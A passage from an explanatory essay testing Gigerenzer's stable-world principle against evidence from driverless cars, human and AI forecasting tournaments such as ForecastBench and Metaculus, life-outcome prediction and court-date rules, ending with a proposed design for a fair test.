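Foundation models could help because their training data cover floods, funerals and crossing guards that a fleet may hardly ever have encountered. In 2024 Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's language model Gemini. It takes camera images and a route instruction and writes out the car's planned path as text. EMMA was good at predicting where cars had gone in recorded drives. But it could handle only a few images at a time, made no use of lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power. Recorded drives are mostly ordinary, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how the model would handle rare situations.

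Another use is to simulate scenes that the fleet has seldom or never recorded. Waymo has built a simulator for this on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The aim is to give cars the unlimited practice that AlphaZero had. Unlike a simulated game of chess, though, a simulated flood may misrepresent how water or frightened drivers behave, and someone still has to think of simulating one.

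It is hard to tell how much any of this has reduced crashes, because Waymo's crash rate has fallen while the company changed its software, maps and service areas, and outsiders cannot separate the effects. The recall filings suggest that recognizing strange scenes is only part of the problem. The car in San Antonio had already detected the water, and Waymos that passed school buses had often stopped for them first. These cars had the relevant information but gave priority to something else, much as the shopkeeping agent Claudius kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero even though it had information that the drink was free next door.

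Retrieval is more obviously useful for planned road closures. Road agencies plan most closures in advance, so a car that receives the list doesn't have to work out from the cones that a ramp is closed. Waymo's changes in June included a better way of identifying planned construction zones. However, a list of planned closures would not have included the police cars on November 6.

### Making the city easier for the cars

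Gigerenzer expected people to become more predictable to accommodate driverless cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that would defeat the purpose of the cars. When someone suggested that bystanders should learn how to behave around them, he replied that if we could change everyone's behavior, we could do it today and prevent traffic deaths without driverless cars.

In practice, driverless cars have mostly had to avoid difficult situations. After the school-bus incidents, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether the company had complied. San Francisco now uses geofences, boundaries on the cars' digital maps, to keep robotaxis out of large events. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks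 and Transit* describes rules that let emergency officials across the state declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave. The rules also set standards for remote staff.

This is a weaker dependence on a stable world than Gigerenzer described. The cars cope with everyday human unpredictability on city streets, and their operators exclude particular times and places where the cars have done badly. This works when the trouble is foreseeable, as with a parade or a storm. When it isn't and an empty Waymo gets stuck, police in Austin knock on the window until the car calls for support.

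## Human and AI forecasters on world events

According to the second half of Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. This supports having a person step in when a robotaxi meets something it can't handle. Most of the cases so far barely test the claim because they involved few or no human competitors. Forecasting tournaments test it more directly. In these tournaments, people and now language models estimate the probability that a war will end or a law will pass, and their answers are scored once the outcome is known.

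### The human record

The political scientist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from experts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 experts commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He found no area in which they clearly outperformed crude extrapolation, such as assuming that a trend would continue, and more sophisticated statistical models did better still. The experts' failure to clearly beat simple rules fits Gigerenzer's view, but the success of the sophisticated models doesn't. Gigerenzer cites the 2008 financial crisis and Donald Trump's victory in 2016 as events that big data could not predict, but most human experts missed them too.

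Later tournaments showed that some people forecast much better than others. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a contest that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered with thousands of volunteers. The two researchers called the most accurate 2% superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Expertise in the subject seems to add little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions and found them equally accurate overall.

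Superforecasters typically start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust in small steps as news arrives. This is closer to Bayesian updating than to the recency heuristic. Their success is evidence that human judgment can work under uncertainty, but not that it works the way Gigerenzer describes.

### ForecastBench

Tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.64. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

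*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is uncertainty that nobody can remove. For an event with a true chance of 70%, it comes to 0.21. Forecasting either 90% or 50% adds 0.04, so overconfidence can worsen the score as much as having no opinion.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data using templates. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its average for the past year. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms. One asked whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the benchmark avoids leakage by asking only about events that have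 not happened yet.

The human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024. The best models have answered entirely different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the price was 0.6 and the event happened, the price scores 0.16. A forecaster who said 0.8 scores 0.04 and gets an adjusted score of −0.12.

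*ForecastBench* (2025) first reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.096 for the superforecasters' median forecast and 0.121 for the public's. No model beat either. By October 2025, the public's median had fallen to 22nd place. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 after adjustment for question difficulty, still behind the superforecasters' 0.081.

The ForecastBench leaderboard now uses the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) reports that on July 6, 2026, the superforecasters still led overall with 69.3 and Lightning Rod's own entry was fourth with 67.7. Ten days later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top AI system, from Cassi AI, was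 statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

### Repeating the market price

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgment. But ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their deadline, and they could submit that price as their forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score this strategy would earn.

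| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own runs of models, no price shown | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own runs of models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. Cassi and the superforecasters beat it, but among so many entries one or two would do so by luck. Dominus argues that these two should be tested separately because other people had singled them out beforehand, and when they are, both have a significant lead. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* found a similar result on 400 past questions, where only its own method significantly beat a baseline that used the crowd's estimate or the past frequency and no language model.

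Repeating the market price as a forecast is like repeating last week's flu figure, and it is about as hard to beat. But this simple rule depends on the complicated work of many traders, whose judgments the price already combines. Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so they were nearly settled and are a poor test of how forecasters handle uncertainty.

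Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the 2024 round was unfair to the humans. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection has merit. The superforecasters worked largely alone, although earlier experiments had found that teams outperform individuals, and they hardly updated their forecasts. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the company adds that the superforecasters faced a great many questions under severe time limits, and that AI developers can now study where the dataset questions come from.

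The adjustment may also be biased in the opposite direction, because it measures everyone against market prices. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI systems now trade heavily on those markets. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by the same margin is harder now than it was for the superforecasters.

### Bots against professionals

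Metaculus, a forecasting platform, puts people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. In the spring of 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions in a contest among 173 bots, which could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the professionals into one team and leading bots into another. For a yes/no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

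In the spring contest, the bots averaged −1.25 against the professionals, the score they would get for giving 79% to an event that happened when the professionals gave it 80%. The 95% interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team might be better. In the previous such contest, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20, which corresponds to 66% against 80%.

Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. The professionals' team also scored higher on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Bots did relatively well on questions with numerical answers and worse on those with a few fixed options, though the samples were small.

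In September, a bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The seasonal contest is open to people and machines, and its hundreds of entrants included four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hindustan Times gives the finishing order but no margin in points, and notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, compares such results to exhibition matches.

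### Search, repeat and average

The leading systems mostly use ordinary language models directed by a program. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Cassi's program had a model split the question into smaller ones, search the web for each, and discard stale or irrelevant pages. Several models then made forecasts, and another model reviewed their reasoning and produced the final forecast. If this differed a lot from the market price, a model could reconsider it, and this step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. The AI company xAI only gave its Grok model search tools, asked for eight forecasts and averaged them.

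As with the flu ensemble, shared mistakes limit what averaging can do. If each of *n* forecasts has an error variance of *v*, and the errors have a correlation of *r*, then

variance of the average = *v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Eight forecasts from one model might have a correlation of 0.8, in which case averaging them removes only 17.5% of the variance. Averaging forecasts from eight different models with a correlation of 0.4 would remove 52.5%. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) argues for mixing models for this reason. Its best set of five forecasts had two from a fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT and Grok. Quality also matters, since Metaculus found that adding bots beyond the best ten made the combined forecast worse.

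Many winning bots also limit how extreme their probabilities can be, because the scoring formula heavily penalizes confident errors. If the professionals give an event a 20% chance, a bot gives it 1%, and the event happens, the bot scores −300. With a floor of 5%, it would have scored −139.

Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. None of the 65 bots it ran with that prompt reached the top ten in the spring. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others, though this may be because better developers do more of everything.

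Telling the Future suggests that research speed matters more than judgment. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question. If speed does matter more, part of the human advantage came from coping with limited time, and faster analysis removes it. This fits Gigerenzer's account of heuristics as tools for intractable problems better than his claim about unstable problems.

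Good Judgment gives a counterexample from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices swung toward an end to the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases. The company says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right, and that an AI system anchored to market prices would have moved with them. The company chose the example itself, and a single event is weak evidence. The example also fits poorly with Gigerenzer's argument, since the superforecasters did well by discounting the latest news.

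### Is a forecasting question already a small world?

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that in most important decisions nobody can list the possible outcomes, so probabilities give a false impression of knowledge. They think a decision-maker should first ask what is going on. One of their examples is the meeting at which President Obama's advisers put the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from about 40% to 95%. Obama called it a coin flip. Kay and King conclude that the numbers obscured how little anyone knew. Tetlock and Dan Gardner had discussed the same meeting in *Superforecasting* (2015) and drew nearly the opposite lesson. They thought that averaging the estimates, to get roughly 70%, would have used what the advisers knew.

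Both views can be right, because the meeting involved two problems. Bin Laden either was or was not in the compound, but no one could list everything that might follow from a raid.

A tournament question resembles the first problem. Its writer has already decided what to ask, set a deadline and defined what counts as a yes. The forecaster knows both possible outcomes and how each will be scored, and so faces a small world with unknown probabilities, which Gigerenzer calls ambiguity. The question writer has to deal with Savage's unsolved problem of how to choose the small world.

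If Gigerenzer's best-known example, Google's flu estimates, is evidence about uncertainty, then so are forecasting tournaments. He could not dismiss the tournaments for having a fixed list of possible answers without also dismissing the flu example, because the figure Google tried to estimate was a percentage between 0 and 100. He counts flu as unstable because of what drives that figure, and the same reasoning applies to a question about a war or an election. Events nobody has thought of can affect the answer, and well-calibrated forecasters allow for them without naming them.

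These contests don't score the separate skill of deciding what to ask. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting start-up Mantic, told The Straits Times that advanced models can now write their own questions, but that doesn't show that they find the ones that matter. Some questions are also hard to settle. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7%, with the caveat that the country doesn't routinely count colds, so it might be impossible to tell whether the rate had halved.

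### Theories that go against the data

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a different objection in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They argue that AI predicts from existing data, while people can form a theory that the data seem to contradict and then look for evidence to support it. Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900, eminent scientists doubted that it was practical, and well-funded attempts had failed. A language model trained on the writing of the time would presumably have predicted that it was impractical too. The Wright brothers instead broke the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and solved each one.

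Hindsight makes the Wright brothers' example look stronger than it is, because we remember them but not the inventors of perpetual-motion machines, who also defied the evidence. Suppose 100 inventors hold unlikely theories and one is right. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it may still be worth backing all 100 if each attempt costs $1 million and a success is worth $200 million. Wilbur Wright kept working on flight despite forecasting it poorly. He later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

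The Wrights also produced new data, using gliders and a wind tunnel. A system that can only read cannot do that, but this is a limit on its access to the world, not on its reasoning, and an AI system that could run experiments might not have this limit. Felin and Holweg's point is still a valid criticism of forecasting contests, which reward accurate probabilities but give no credit for the theory that changes those probabilities.

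Theories may predict AI progress better than past frequencies do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. People who reasoned from a big idea, such as scaling laws, may have done better. But the misses could also be one large correlated error. Human superforecasters made it too, so the example favors reasoning from theory rather than human forecasters over AI ones.

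### Start-ups, strategies and medical advice

Some studies have tested language models on tasks closer to open-ended judgment. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) used material from a start-up accelerator and a competition, and found that language models generated and evaluated strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Doshi and co-authors (2025) had language models compare business models in two sets of 60. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining them produced rankings that resembled those of human experts.

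Agreement with experts is a weak standard here because a model that has learned investors' preferences will reproduce their mistakes. Felin and Holweg would also expect the best ideas to be among those that experts reject. Checking the model's judgments against the start-ups' actual results would take years and many more cases, since a set of 60 contains only about three successes if one start-up in twenty succeeds.

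Kopka and Feufel's *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* tested whether prompts based on research on human judgment improve medical advice. Ten ChatGPT models were given 45 descriptions of real patients' symptoms and had to choose among emergency care, ordinary medical care and self-care. Accuracy was 63.3% when the prompt simply asked for the answer. It rose to 67.6% when the prompt told the models to reason as experienced people do in familiar situations, by recognizing the type of case and imagining how a course of action would turn out. A prompt to form a hypothesis and revise it if the facts didn't fit gave 66.7%.

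The gain is small and comes from self-care cases, where accuracy rose from 13.4% to 29.8% with the second prompt. There were only 13 such cases, so this amounts to about two more correct answers per run. Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because 30 of the 45 patients needed ordinary care. A rule that sent everyone to a doctor would score 66.7%, as high as the third prompt, while missing both emergencies. The study supports Gigerenzer's idea that psychology can improve algorithms on ill-defined problems. It had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

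### What a fair test would need

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026, which would address the problem of outdated human scores. Good Judgment also wants questions from real decision-makers, several formats and time horizons, and forecasts that both people and AI systems can update. The people should work in teams, some with AI tools, since many forecasters already use them. The contest should also include simple baselines, such as the market price and the past frequency.

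If the bots kept trailing the professionals by 1.25 points and the scores varied as much as they did in the spring, Metaculus would need about 830 questions instead of 99 to show that the professionals were really ahead.

The questions should include conditional ones, such as how a new law would affect crime if it passed, because decisions depend on the answers. When the institute tested such questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten's report, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Its researchers now study cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This solves the measurement problem, but only for a world with fixed rules.

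Organizers could test the part that Kay and King care about by giving people and AI systems the same briefing on a country or an industry and asking each to list the developments most worth watching over the next two years. Each list would have to be short, so that no one could win by naming everything. Independent judges would later write down what had mattered most, before seeing the lists, and then count how many of those developments each side had named.

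## Whether the principle can be tested

A defender of the stable-world principle can call a field stable after a complex method wins there, or unstable after it loses. Unless someone classifies the field before the results come in, no result can count against the principle. This problem arose with the M5 results on Walmart's sales.

Gigerenzer himself criticized this kind of reasoning in *Personal Reflections on Theory and Psychology* (2010). He complained that parts of psychology had replaced theories with surrogates such as "circular restatements of the phenomenon", one-word explanations and lists of general dichotomies. "Stable or unstable" is also a dichotomy, so by his standard it needs a more precise theory behind it.

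### Translation and the weather

The notes to Gigerenzer's El Podcast interview list translation beside chess as a task where AI works, and quote him saying that AI works well "where tomorrow is like yesterday". Yet translation is a large world by Gigerenzer's formal definition, because people constantly write sentences that nobody has written before, and no one could list them all. Twenty-five years ago, when machines translated badly, this novelty would have been a convincing explanation for their failures.

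The relationship between a sentence and its meaning mostly holds steady. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) shows how much a language model can do with such regularities. Given text in which nonsense words had replaced the real ones, a model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair".

Weather is the opposite case. Its physical laws never change, but the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every two days, a tenth of a degree becomes more than three degrees after ten days. Yet neural networks trained on decades of past weather, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, now forecast several days ahead about as well as the best physics-based simulations. Predicting that the weather will stay as it is today, the meteorological version of the recency heuristic, works poorly that far ahead.

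It makes more sense to call the particular relationship a model relies on stable than a whole field. The relation between one day's air pressure and the next day's wind is nearly the same as it was in 1990, whereas the relation between Google searches and flu changed within a few years. Gigerenzer could not easily separate the two cases by saying that the laws of weather are fixed, because the biology of flu is also fairly constant and he counts flu as unstable.

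### Claims made in advance

The charge of circularity is less fair where Gigerenzer named a field before the results were known. In 2023 he asked why AI could beat the best chess players but struggled with captchas, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Programs have since learned to solve common kinds of captcha, such as picking out the squares that contain a traffic light.

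Captchas were always a strange example of an unstable world, because a traffic light in a photograph doesn't change and whoever made the puzzle usually knows the answer. Website owners introduce new puzzles when programs crack the old ones, but the programs were failing at puzzles that had stayed the same. In an earlier interview, Gigerenzer said that children can recognize American school buses after seeing one or a few, while neural networks need thousands of pictures and may still mistake yellow stripes for a bus. This is a fair criticism of how much data the networks needed, but it doesn't concern change.

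Gigerenzer classifies face recognition as a stable problem, and it works well when conditions match the training data. When people began wearing masks in 2020, systems from before the pandemic made many more errors, and developers trained new ones that made fewer errors on masked faces. Someone who classified the problem as stable in 2019 would therefore have been right only until the following spring.

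Gigerenzer makes a firmer commitment in his 2022 book. *human relevances last gasp*, a hostile review by the blogger performativebafflement, quotes a passage in which he gives hiring an employee, forecasting an election, and predicting infection rates of flu or COVID-19 as examples of uncertainty. In the interview about school buses, he also said there was "no evidence" that deep learning and complex models do better than simple rules under uncertainty.

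Together these statements make a testable claim, and it has arguably proved false for epidemics, where Google's revised system ranked first in the live disease forecasts of 2025–26. A defender could argue that one season is too short a record, but could no longer claim that flu had been stable all along.

In the interview *Risikokompetenz* (2026), Gigerenzer still distinguishes risk from uncertainty and calls algorithmic recommendations about people, such as which manager to hire, error-prone. They surely are, but a test of the principle would have to compare their errors with those of a simple rule or an experienced recruiter.

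### Children's grades and missed court dates

Gigerenzer's claim that complex methods gain little has better support in predictions about individual people. His best evidence is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Researchers had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. The challenge gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

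The organizers scored predictions by how much of the squared error they removed, compared with predicting the average for everyone:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors / sum of squared errors when predicting the average)

The best *R*² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An *R*² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be without a model, because √0.8 is 0.89. At 0.05, the error is less than 3% smaller.

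The benchmark was an ordinary regression with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was 9. The best entries were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many were worse. Combining the entries hardly helped, because their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the winning margin is hard to compare across outcomes, partly because some outcomes were much rarer than others. In the training data, 6% of the families had been evicted and 23% had a caregiver in job training.

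The challenge was only an out-of-sample test in Gigerenzer's terms, although he cites it as evidence about unstable situations. Its design excluded change, because the teams saw the age-15 outcomes for half the families and predicted those of the other half, who belonged to the same generation and took part in the same round of the survey. Salganik and colleagues note that forecasting from the earlier data alone would have been harder.

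Two other explanations fit better. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They divided prediction error into irreducible error, which is the noise in the formula that Gigerenzer and Brighton use, and learning error, which combines bias and variance.

Irreducible error comes from differences between people who look identical in the data. One boy, whom the researchers call Charles, attended an online school from his basement for a term and spent much of it playing video games. A survey from age 9 could not have recorded this. His grade average was 1.75, but the best model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

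Learning error was probably large too, because the teams had only 2,121 training cases for grades. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000, a linear model with a term for each variable and each pair of variables would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate.

Neither kind of error requires the world to change. A fair coin's flips are unpredictable even though its odds stay the same, and no method, simple or complex, can predict them better than any other. A tie between a model with four variables and one with thousands is therefore weak evidence of instability.

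Better inputs might also break the tie. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by Britons born in 1958 predicted these outcomes about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The study doesn't show whether the same models would work for today's pupils, which a test of change would need to establish.

Gigerenzer's evidence from the courts has a similar weakness. COMPAS, a commercial program that American judges have consulted about more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables. It is no more accurate than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. For the related problem of predicting who will miss a court date, Gigerenzer describes a rule with just two features:

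| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |

The threshold is 3.5, so the rule would release a 25-year-old who has never missed a court date (2 points) but not a 25-year-old who has missed one (4 points). On data from 165,000 cases, the rule matched complex models with 64 features and did better than human judges.

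This is excellent evidence for simple rules, but it counts against the half of the principle that favors human judgment. It also suggests that the problem is fairly stable. The rule's points come from past cases and stay fixed, so it can keep working only while age and past absences predict future absences in much the same way.

### The review that found 27% more error

Gigerenzer relies on a 2015 review by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong for the general claim that complexity does harm. They collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods and reported that complexity increased error by 27% on average.

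They counted a method as simple if decision-makers could easily understand it. This definition is a weakness because it depends on the decision-maker and is a poor guide to how much data a method uses or how quickly it updates. Their sample is also a weakness, because it consisted of comparisons that researchers had chosen to make and publish, and a simple method that beats a sophisticated one makes a more interesting paper than the reverse. The review also appeared before M4 and M5, which complex methods won.

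Averages of percentage changes can mislead as well. If a complex method doubles a simple method's error on one problem and halves it on another, the average change is (100 − 50)/2 = 25% more error, even though each method was twice as accurate as the other on one problem. Without the individual results, nobody can tell how much this affected the 27%.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that instability was the cause. Gigerenzer adds that explanation himself when he says complexity does harm in ill-defined problems that change over time. To support it, the review would have to show that complexity did more harm in unstable problems than in stable ones.

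### Weights of 4, 2 and 1

Gigerenzer and his colleagues have set out conditions that a researcher can check before comparing methods, in work going back to Todd and Gigerenzer's *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (2000) and earlier. His best defense is therefore that his research on ecological rationality has never depended on a loose division of the world into two kinds.

One condition is that the cue weights are noncompensatory, meaning that less important cues, even combined, can never outweigh a more important one. Suppose the café owner is choosing between two sites for a second café, using three yes/no cues: an office block nearby (weight 4), parking (weight 2) and a bus stop (weight 1). These weights are noncompensatory because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. A site with only the office block scores 4, so it beats a site with only parking and a bus stop, which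 scores 3.

Take-the-best, a heuristic that chooses between two options using the first cue on which they differ, therefore always makes the same choice as the full weighted sum. Here it picks A based on the office block alone. If the weights were 4, 3 and 2, site B would score 5 to A's 4, so the weighted sum would pick B while take-the-best would still pick A.

Gigerenzer cites research that found this condition, or one of two related ones, to be common in a large and varied collection of data sets. This answers the charge of circularity, because a researcher can estimate the weights from past data and predict where take-the-best will do well.

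But it is an answer about take-the-best, and noncompensatory weights have no particular connection with change. The heuristic will work for as long as the weights stay at 4, 2 and 1. If customers start to arrive by car and the weights become 1, 4 and 2, site B becomes the better choice, but a regression with the old weights and a heuristic with the old order will both still choose site A. His conditions for tallying, which weights all cues equally, are more relevant to change because they include a move to a different population, along with scarce data and the lack of a dominant cue.

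### A version that could fail

Researchers could test the principle by checking whether a complex method's lead over a simple one shrinks as instability rises, when both have the same information. In the comparison of Google Flu Trends with last week's figure, the two methods had different information. Researchers would also have to choose how to measure instability and complexity before seeing any results.

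One possible measure of instability is how often the series has jumped to a new level, and how large those jumps were compared with its usual scatter. The café's jump from 52 lunches to 70 was three times its daily standard deviation of 6. This measure is easy to calculate but misses changes in the relationship between two series. The link between flu and searches, for example, can drift for years without an obvious break in either.

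Another possible measure of instability is how fast a model goes out of date. Researchers would fit a standard model once, freeze it, and track its error over the following months. If it misses by 10% in the first month and by 15% in the twelfth, its error has grown by half. They would need to repeat this from many starting dates so that they don't mistake a month that is hard to predict for decay, and the frozen model should not be one of the models being compared. This seems the better measure because it separates instability from difficulty. For example, a model can't predict the flips of a fair coin better than chance, but its error doesn't grow over time.

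Testing the principle also requires a measure of complexity. A parameter count is inadequate, because the stock-market model with 12,000 coefficients behaved much like a weighted average of 12 returns. Researchers could instead refit each method to slightly different samples and record how much its forecasts change. They should separately report how much history each method uses and how often it updates.

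The comparison has to exclude the effect of noise, or irreducible error. Suppose the complex method's learning error is 5 and the simple method's is 15. If the irreducible error is 10, the totals are 15 and 25, so the complex method's error is 40% lower. If the irreducible error is 100, the totals are 105 and 115, and the complex method's error is only 9% lower, although neither method's learning error has changed. The difference in squared error is 10 in both cases, so it is a safer measure than the percentage, provided the scale of the outcomes is similar.

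The test should also include a complex method that updates often. Otherwise it would repeat the confusion between complexity and slow updating. The leads below are invented, and measured against the same simple rule:

| Problems | Complex method, fitted once | Complex method, updated often |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 15% ahead | 15% ahead |
| Unstable, if complexity is the weakness | 20% behind | 5% behind |
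| Unstable, if slow updating is the weakness | 20% behind | 15% ahead |

The result in the last row would refute the claim that complexity itself is the trouble. So would a finding that complex methods' lead over simple ones grew as problems became less stable. A single win for a complex method in an unstable field would not refute the claim, which is about the trend across many problems. If the lead shrank but never disappeared, Gigerenzer would be right that complex methods lose ground as stability falls, but wrong that they do no better than simple ones under uncertainty.

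As Gigerenzer might object, a count of past breaks turns uncertainty into risk and can't include an event nobody has imagined, but the measure only has to rank problems roughly. His own advice also depends on a ranking of this kind, since he tells people offered an AI product to decide first whether the situation is stable, and to "keep away" if it isn't. A manager who can follow that advice can write down her classification before anyone tests the product. Independent judges could do the same for a hundred problems.

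### Studies that come close

Some studies have parts of this design, including the tests of networks on switching sequences and the flu forecasts from unusual and more normal seasons. Gigerenzer cites work by Dosi and co-authors in which the recency heuristic predicted demand better than complex economic models in volatile conditions. Those economies were simulated, so instability was easy to control, but it is unclear how closely they resemble a real market.

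He also cites a comparison across 27 retail businesses, in which a rule based on how recently customers had bought something predicted their future purchases as accurately as logistic regression and random forests. With more businesses, researchers could rank them by how fast a frozen model goes out of date and see whether the rule does best in the businesses where models go out of date fastest.

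M4 would be an easy place to start because its series already have forecasts from simple and complex methods. Researchers could rank the series by their past breaks without looking at the outcomes. They could then use simulated environments to test changes that are rare in the record. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes how to generate many realistic learning tasks with a language model, and researchers could add changes to these tasks at a chosen rate.

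For foundation models, the test would also need to measure how closely each problem resembles the training data. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argue that understanding these models requires considering the task they were trained on, predicting the next word of Internet text. A model might do well at translation because its training data contains so much of it, and badly at deciphering an obscure code whose rules never change. If familiarity predicted success better than stability did, the principle would be of little use for choosing where to apply such models.

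The claim about human judgment needs its own test, in which people make forecasts for the same problems from the same information. If they did no better than the simple rule as instability rose, the evidence would favor the rule over the judgment of the person using it.
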